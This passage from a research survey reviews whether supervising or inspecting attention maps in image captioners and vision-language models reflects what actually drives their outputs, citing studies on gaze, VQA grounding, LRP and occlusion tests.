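He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019), in *Human Attention in Image Captioning*, tested whether images on which a model's attention was more human-like also got better captions. They recorded the eye movements of five people who described 1,000 images aloud, then compared these with the attention maps of the 2015 soft-attention model. The results suggest no relationship. The rank correlation with a caption's CIDEr score was 0.01 for how well the model's attention matched where people looked, and −0.05 for the distance between the model's sequence of attention and theirs.

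This doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, because matching human gaze is a different test from matching a box. The gaze comparison averages the model's attention maps over all the words of the caption, so a model that attends to the dog when it writes "man" and to the man when it writes "dog" would do just as well as one that gets both right. People also described only 44% of the objects they fixated, although they fixated 96% of the objects they described.

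He and colleagues did improve captions by using gaze differently. They trained a model to predict where people look while describing a picture, and let the captioner attend only to regions around those points. CIDEr rose from 35.2 to 41.6 on Flickr30k. It reached 40.3 when the predictions were learned from people who looked at pictures without describing them. So most of the gain came from predicting which parts of a picture generally interest people, or from the other changes to the model, neither of which required matching regions to words.

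The most awkward result for attention supervision comes from visual question answering (VQA). In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied HINT, which trains a model's answers to be most sensitive to the image regions people marked as important. They used VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test questions, so a model that has memorised them does badly. They averaged each figure over five runs.

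| Regions used in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1% |
| Marked by people | 48.2% |
| The reverse of what people marked | 48.0% |
| Random | 48.1% |

Random regions helped as much as the right ones. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss acts as regularisation, which stops the model from fitting the training data too closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with human regions. On VQAv2, where training and test questions have similar answers, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. A model trained without regions reached 48.9% on VQA-CPv2 using a crude penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero and was applied to 1% of the training data.

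This carries over to captioning only in part. HINT supervises the sensitivity of the answer, not the attention weights, and forgetting can raise scores on VQA-CPv2 in a way that it doesn't on Flickr30k. But Flickr30k is fairly small, so a captioner trained on it could also benefit from regularisation, which might easily produce a gain of 0.9 in BLEU-4.

Training captioners on shuffled boxes would test whether captions improve because attention is trained on the right region. One group of models would learn from words alone, a second from words and the true boxes, and a third from words and size-matched boxes taken from phrases in other images. Each group would need several runs. The shuffled boxes would keep the additional loss and any preference for the centre of the picture, and remove only the match between word and region. If the third group's captions improved as much as the second's,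 that match would not be the cause of the improvement. Liu and colleagues compared only the first two conditions.

### Supervision in vision-language models

In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) fine-tune current vision-language models with a close descendant of the 2017 loss, applied to the attention from the last token of the answer to the image patches. They average the maps over the heads in each layer, rescale the patch weights to sum to 1 and measure the KL divergence from a target map. This differs from the 2017 loss only by a term that depends only on the target, so the two losses give identical gradients. In the four-cell example, an even spread would give a loss of 0.693 and a perfect match a loss of zero. For objects with boxes, they mark only a line through the middle of the box and blur it slightly, so that the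 loss doesn't reward attention to the corners.

The experiments tested counting, line tracing, pointing and object location, not captioning. Fine-tuned on words alone, Qwen2.5-VL counted the intersections of two lines correctly 62.6% of the time, and adding the attention loss raised this to 70.2%. The word-only model got most of its counts right even though patches containing intersections received less attention than the average patch. Accuracy in giving the coordinates of objects in photographs rose from 26.3% to 35.8%, while accuracy on RefCOCO, where the model already did well, rose from 90.7% to 91.5%. The counting result is the most relevant to captions because the pointing and location tasks directly measure what the loss trains.

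In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a score much like attention correctness as a reward. For each image patch, they multiply the attention weight by how much the patch's content raises the score of the generated token, and trace this through the model's written reasoning to its answer. The reward is the share of the total that falls inside a human-drawn box. They also reward correct answers and the right format. During training, they sample eight responses to each question and reinforce those that receive higher rewards than the others.

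In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share inside the box was 19.3% before training, 25.3% after the same training without the saliency reward, and 30.1% with it. More than half of the improvement came without the saliency reward. Adding that reward raised the average over nine question-answering benchmarks by 1.5 points. A version trained on the saliency reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6 points of the full method. This could mean that the model mostly needed to learn to look at the right region. But given the result of Shrestha and colleagues, a comparison with randomly placed boxes is also needed.

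Other recent work supervises the image patches instead of the attention weights. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, apply the model's own word-prediction layer to each patch, and train patches inside a cat's box to predict "cat" and the others not to. Compared with fine-tuning on words alone, this raised the overlap between Qwen2.5-VL's maps and the true object regions on RefCOCO from 65.1% to 71.2%. Accuracy on POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture, rose from 90.5% to 93.9%, but accuracy on the general questions of VQAv2 rose only from 80.6% to 80.9%. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, which trains the direction of each patch's vector instead, reports a similar pattern, with POPE up from 87.5% to 89.9% and VQAv2 from 80.6% to 81.2%.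 The POPE gains are the most relevant to captioning, because captions often name absent objects, though answering yes or no about an object is easier than leaving it out of a description.

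## Testing whether an attention map explains a word

Training on human boxes makes attention maps look more like what people expect, but the model may still have written the word for another reason. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people expect, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, require an interpretable model's explanations to be both plausible and faithful. They count an explanation as faithful even when the output is wrong, as long as it shows what produced the error. For the caption about a woman holding a clock that wasn't there, a faithful map would show what the model mistook for a clock.

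Attention correctness measures only plausibility, since nothing in the calculation depends on how the word's probability would change if the image were different.

### Four cases

Suppose the model writes "shovel" and the picture contains one.

| | The word depends on the shovel | The word doesn't depend on the shovel |
|---|---|---|
| **Map on the shovel** | The map looks right and shows real evidence | The map looks right, but the word came from somewhere else, such as the preceding words |
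| **Map off the shovel** | The map misses evidence that reached the word by another route | The map looks wrong, but may show the real evidence, such as the sand |

Attention correctness is high in the top row and low in the bottom row, in both columns. In the bottom left case, the LSTM might have stored information about the shovel in its hidden state several words earlier.

Recent vision-language models may provide examples of the top right case. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that these models' deep layers often focus on the region containing the evidence even when the answer is wrong. In *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), attention sometimes falls on the right region while the text gives it the wrong attribute. But the model could also have used the region and misread it, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that it ignored the region.

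Supervised attention moves maps from the bottom row to the top. The attention loss falls as the map gets closer to the target, so minimising it makes the map more plausible. It doesn't measure whether the word depends on the attended cells. The word loss may create that dependence, because the shovel's vectors help to predict "shovel", but it isn't guaranteed to. When Ma and colleagues forced attention towards noisy targets, grounding got worse but the captions stayed about as good.

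### A test for one word

To find out which case applies, a researcher has to change the input and see what happens to the word. The model should receive the same preceding words each time, since otherwise it may start a different sentence in which "shovel" would not fit.

1. **Compare the map with other boxes.** Score the map on the true box, on the same box shifted elsewhere, and on random boxes of the same size. If the true box doesn't score higher, the map has no visible link to the object.
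2. **Cover the attended region.** Replace the most heavily weighted cells with grey and record the word's new probability. Do the same for a random region of equal size.
3. **Cover the object itself**, wherever the map falls.
4. **Measure what the preceding words contribute.** Replace the whole image with grey to see how probable the word is from the sentence alone. Then restore the image and remove individual words, such as "yellow".

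The position of the random boxes matters in step 1. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) analyzed four vision-language models on 1,800 image-question pairs and found attention disproportionately concentrated along the image border. A control box at the edge could therefore receive a lot of attention weight for any word.

The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Input | Probability of "shovel" |
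|---|---|
| Full image | 0.60 |
| Attended region covered | 0.57 |
| Random region covered | 0.58 |
| Shovel covered | 0.15 |
| Whole image grey | 0.12 |

Covering the attended region lowers the probability by 0.03, hardly more than covering a random one. Covering the shovel lowers it by 0.45, nearly all of the 0.48 that the image contributes. So the word depends on the shovel, but the map doesn't show this dependence, which is the bottom left case. If the probability had stayed at 0.55 with the shovel covered and 0.50 with the whole image grey, the model would have been predicting the word mostly from the earlier words in the sentence, and even a map exactly on the shovel would have been a poor explanation.

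A small drop is harder to interpret than a large one. If the picture has two shovels, covering just one may change little because the other is enough. A large drop can also be misleading because a grey rectangle is unlike anything in the training photographs, so the test is worth repeating with a blur instead.

Covering pixels also affects every route from the image to the word. To test the attention route alone, a researcher can leave the image intact, set the attention weights on the shovel to zero and rescale the rest. If this has no effect on the word, but covering the shovel has a large effect, the information arrived by another route, such as the LSTM's starting state.

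### The dispute over attention in text models

Researchers first ran tests like these on text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained LSTMs with attention to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if attention is a faithful explanation, its weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and a very different set of weights should produce a different output.

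The first test was to compare each word's attention weight with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word, and with the effect of deleting the word. On IMDB film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts, both were about 0.1.

For the second test, they shuffled the weights at random and then searched for weights that left the output nearly unchanged but differed as much as possible from the originals. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on "waste". They found an alternative that put the weight on "was" and gave the same prediction.

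Attention correlated more strongly with the gradient in a simpler model that processes each word separately, at about 0.65 on the same film reviews. In an LSTM, the vector at "waste" also contains information from the words around it, so weight on that position isn't weight on that word alone. Image captioners have the same problem, because each cell's vector depends on an area wider than the cell itself. The problem is probably worse in a transformer, where patches exchange information at every layer.

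Serrano and Smith tested only whether attention ranks the inputs to the attention layer correctly. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether a text classifier changed its decision. Then they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Across four datasets, removing the highest weight changed the decision when removing the random weight did not in 8% to 12% of cases. Neither removal changed it in 84% to 90%.

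They also removed inputs one at a time until the model's decision changed. Going in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than going in random order. But in 10 of the 16 models, going in order of gradient took even fewer for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had constructed them separately for each text after training, so no model had learned to produce them. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if other explanations are possible.

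They first retrained the classifiers with attention fixed to be uniform. On one news dataset, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a task barely needs attention, getting the same output from different weights is little evidence about attention in other tasks. They then trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points. On a dataset of hospital records, the attention for one class varied so much between these models that the differences Jain and Wallace found looked less remarkable.

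Finally, they trained a complete model to give the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. This worked, though the attention differed less than when it was altered text by text. To check whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they imposed the weights on a simple network that sees each word without its context. The table gives this network's F1 scores on two sets of hospital records and two sets of film reviews (SST and IMDB).

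| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Ordinary attention helped on every dataset, and the adversarial weights did much worse on three of the four. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that a particular output depended on the words with the most weight. Jain and Wallace's objection still applies to an individual caption word until someone tests that dependence directly.

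Captioners may behave differently from these classifiers. A binary classifier reduces a review to one number, and many combinations of words can lead to the same number. A captioner has to choose one word out of roughly ten thousand, and the evidence for a word like "shovel" may be in only one part of the image.

Question answering is closer to that situation, and attention holds up somewhat better there. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that random shuffling had much more effect on question answering over news articles. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training produced different weights for classification but not for question answering. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), removing inputs in order of attention quickly changed the answers of an ordinary LSTM. However, Jain and Wallace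 measured a correlation of only 0.20 between attention and gradients on the news questions. A captioner can also rely on the words it has already written instead of the image.

### Captioning models put to the test

Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) tested captioners directly in *Explain and Improve*. They compared attention maps with methods that trace a word's score back through the network:

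- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the score of the word and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contribution. Every pixel and every preceding word ends up with a positive score if it supported the word and a negative one if it counted against it.
- **Grad-CAM** weights the image features by the gradient of the word's score, which gives a coarse map. Guided Grad-CAM combines this with a finer gradient map.

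Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can show what the model used from the attended cells but not why it attended to them.

The grounding experiment extends attention correctness to these methods by measuring the share of a map's positive relevance that falls inside the object's box. It uses about 4,700 correctly predicted object words in COCO for each of two captioners. The finer methods, including LRP and Guided Grad-CAM, generally matched or exceeded attention, except on the captioner with eight attention heads, where attention did particularly well. But Sun and colleagues used the best of the eight heads' scores for each word, which favours noisy maps in the same way as taking the maximum over the words of a phrase.

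In the ablation experiment, the researchers covered the 20 patches that each method ranked highest and had the model recaption the image. Across 9,645 object words, the original word disappeared more often when the covered patches were chosen by the finer methods than by attention. So an attention map can score about as well as the finer methods on attention correctness and still be worse at finding the pixels the word depends on. The test is slightly imprecise, because a word can also disappear when the new caption happens to describe the image differently.

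For each method, they also removed the three preceding words it ranked highest and measured the drop in the next word's probability. Removing the words LRP ranked highest caused the largest and most frequent drops, both for object words and for words like "the". An attention map over the image can't be tested this way, since it assigns no weight to the preceding words.

Hallucinated words are the hardest case for attention correctness because the named object has no bounding box to score the map against. Sun and colleagues took 1,027 correct and 715 hallucinated uses of common object words on Flickr30k and tried to distinguish them using four simple statistics of each map, such as its mean. The table gives the best result for each method as an AUC, the probability of ranking a correct word above a hallucinated one (chance is 0.5).

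| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.602 |
| Model's own gate between image and text | 0.601 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.574 |
| Attention map | 0.560 |

None of these would make a good detector, and picking the best of four statistics inflates the results for all of them except the gate, which has only one. LRP is more useful for diagnosing individual errors. For several hallucinated words, it gave mostly negative scores to the image, which suggests that the words came from the sentence. When a model called a yellow frisbee a banana, the frisbee's pixels had positive scores, so the model had used the right part of the image but misidentified the object.

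Sun and colleagues then used the relevance scores in training, without human-drawn boxes. They strengthened the features that supported a word, weakened those that opposed it, and trained the model to predict the caption from the adjusted features. For one captioner on Flickr30k, the average precision of common object words rose from 60.7 to 65.0, while CIDEr fell from 53.3 to 52.2. Most other gains were smaller, and the eight-head captioner hardly benefited on COCO.

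### Vision-language models

In the most thorough recent test, *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) examined models that answer questions about chest X-rays, where a convincing but unfaithful map could do real harm. They compared the maps with shifted and random boxes, measured how much of each map fell inside outlines drawn by radiologists, and covered the image one patch at a time to see which patches affected the answer.

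Every vision-language model with a usable attention map failed at least one check. In the base version of MedGemma, the true boxes received less attention (0.037) than any of the controls (0.042 for shifted boxes and 0.052 for random boxes further away). Its attention also correlated at −0.098 with the effect of covering each patch, so patches that mattered more tended to get slightly less attention. For Qwen3-VL, a general model, the correlation was −0.117.

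LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image. The test needs to measure how much the text contributes, because a map can't explain how the image led to an answer if the model barely used the image.

Two ordinary X-ray classifiers served as controls, and both passed all three checks according to the audit's summary. The detailed results, however, list only two passes for one of them, DenseNet. Its map placed 20.9% of its weight inside the radiologists' outlines, about the same as the best vision-language map (21.4%), so the contrast with the classifiers is weaker than it first appears. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, at about 0.05 to 0.06.

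The audit also averages attention over heads, which hides the few localisation heads that Kang and colleagues found. But integrated gradients, a standard method based on the model's output, also correlated negatively with the effect of covering patches in MedGemma, so the problem isn't limited to averaged attention.

*AnswerMap* builds its map from the model's output probabilities alone, without using attention. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows each band alone to the model and asks whether the object is in it, for a total of 16 questions. The value of each cell is the probability of "yes" for its horizontal band multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its vertical band.

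To test the maps, the experiments covered the top eighth of the image according to each method and counted how many correct answers changed:

| Region covered | Questions about text in images | Questions about objects and relations |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention maps did better than a random region on the first set of questions but not on the second. The output-based maps did much better on both, although covering one cell at a time took 65 questions per map.

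*AnswerMap* also did well on hallucinations. When a model said that a named object was in the picture, the highest value in the map separated true from false claims with an AUC of 0.833. This can't be compared directly with the 0.602 for LRP, which comes from older models writing captions. Such a map shows where the model recognises a shovel when asked about one, but the model may have written "shovel" in its caption for another reason, so the covering test is still necessary.

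### When maps are faithful

Some attention maps pass a covering test. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model that selects image regions by attention. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, covering the regions with the most attention reduced the model's accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%. Covering random regions of the same size reduced it only to 77.7%. This is strong evidence that the model's answers depend on the regions it attends to.

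Attention in the right layers can also fall on the relevant part of the image. *VisionQ* (2026) reports that maps from selected layers of three models distinguished the region containing the evidence from the rest of the image with an AUC of 0.84. Because people marked the regions, this is evidence of plausibility. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) adds causal evidence for individual heads by showing that disabling a small set of them removes attention from the object and makes the model draw its bounding box in the wrong place.

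A model's accuracy can depend on the patches it attends to even when the appearance of its attention map doesn't predict whether its answer is correct. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated a map was and whether the answer was correct. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. In *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (2026), attention was a weak predictor of which parts of the image a model used, but it was a better predictor than the amount of visual detail the model had stored about each part.

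Removing attention sinks can make a map more plausible while the output stays nearly the same. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that the map's peak often moves onto the relevant object when the sinks are removed.

Faithfulness also varies from one image to the next. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, which found that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. This could happen because the model ignores those regions, or because several of them contain enough evidence on their own. Covering one region at a time can't distinguish these explanations. It would help to show the model only one attended region and grey out everything else. If "shovel" remains much more probable than with a fully grey image, that region contains evidence the model can use.
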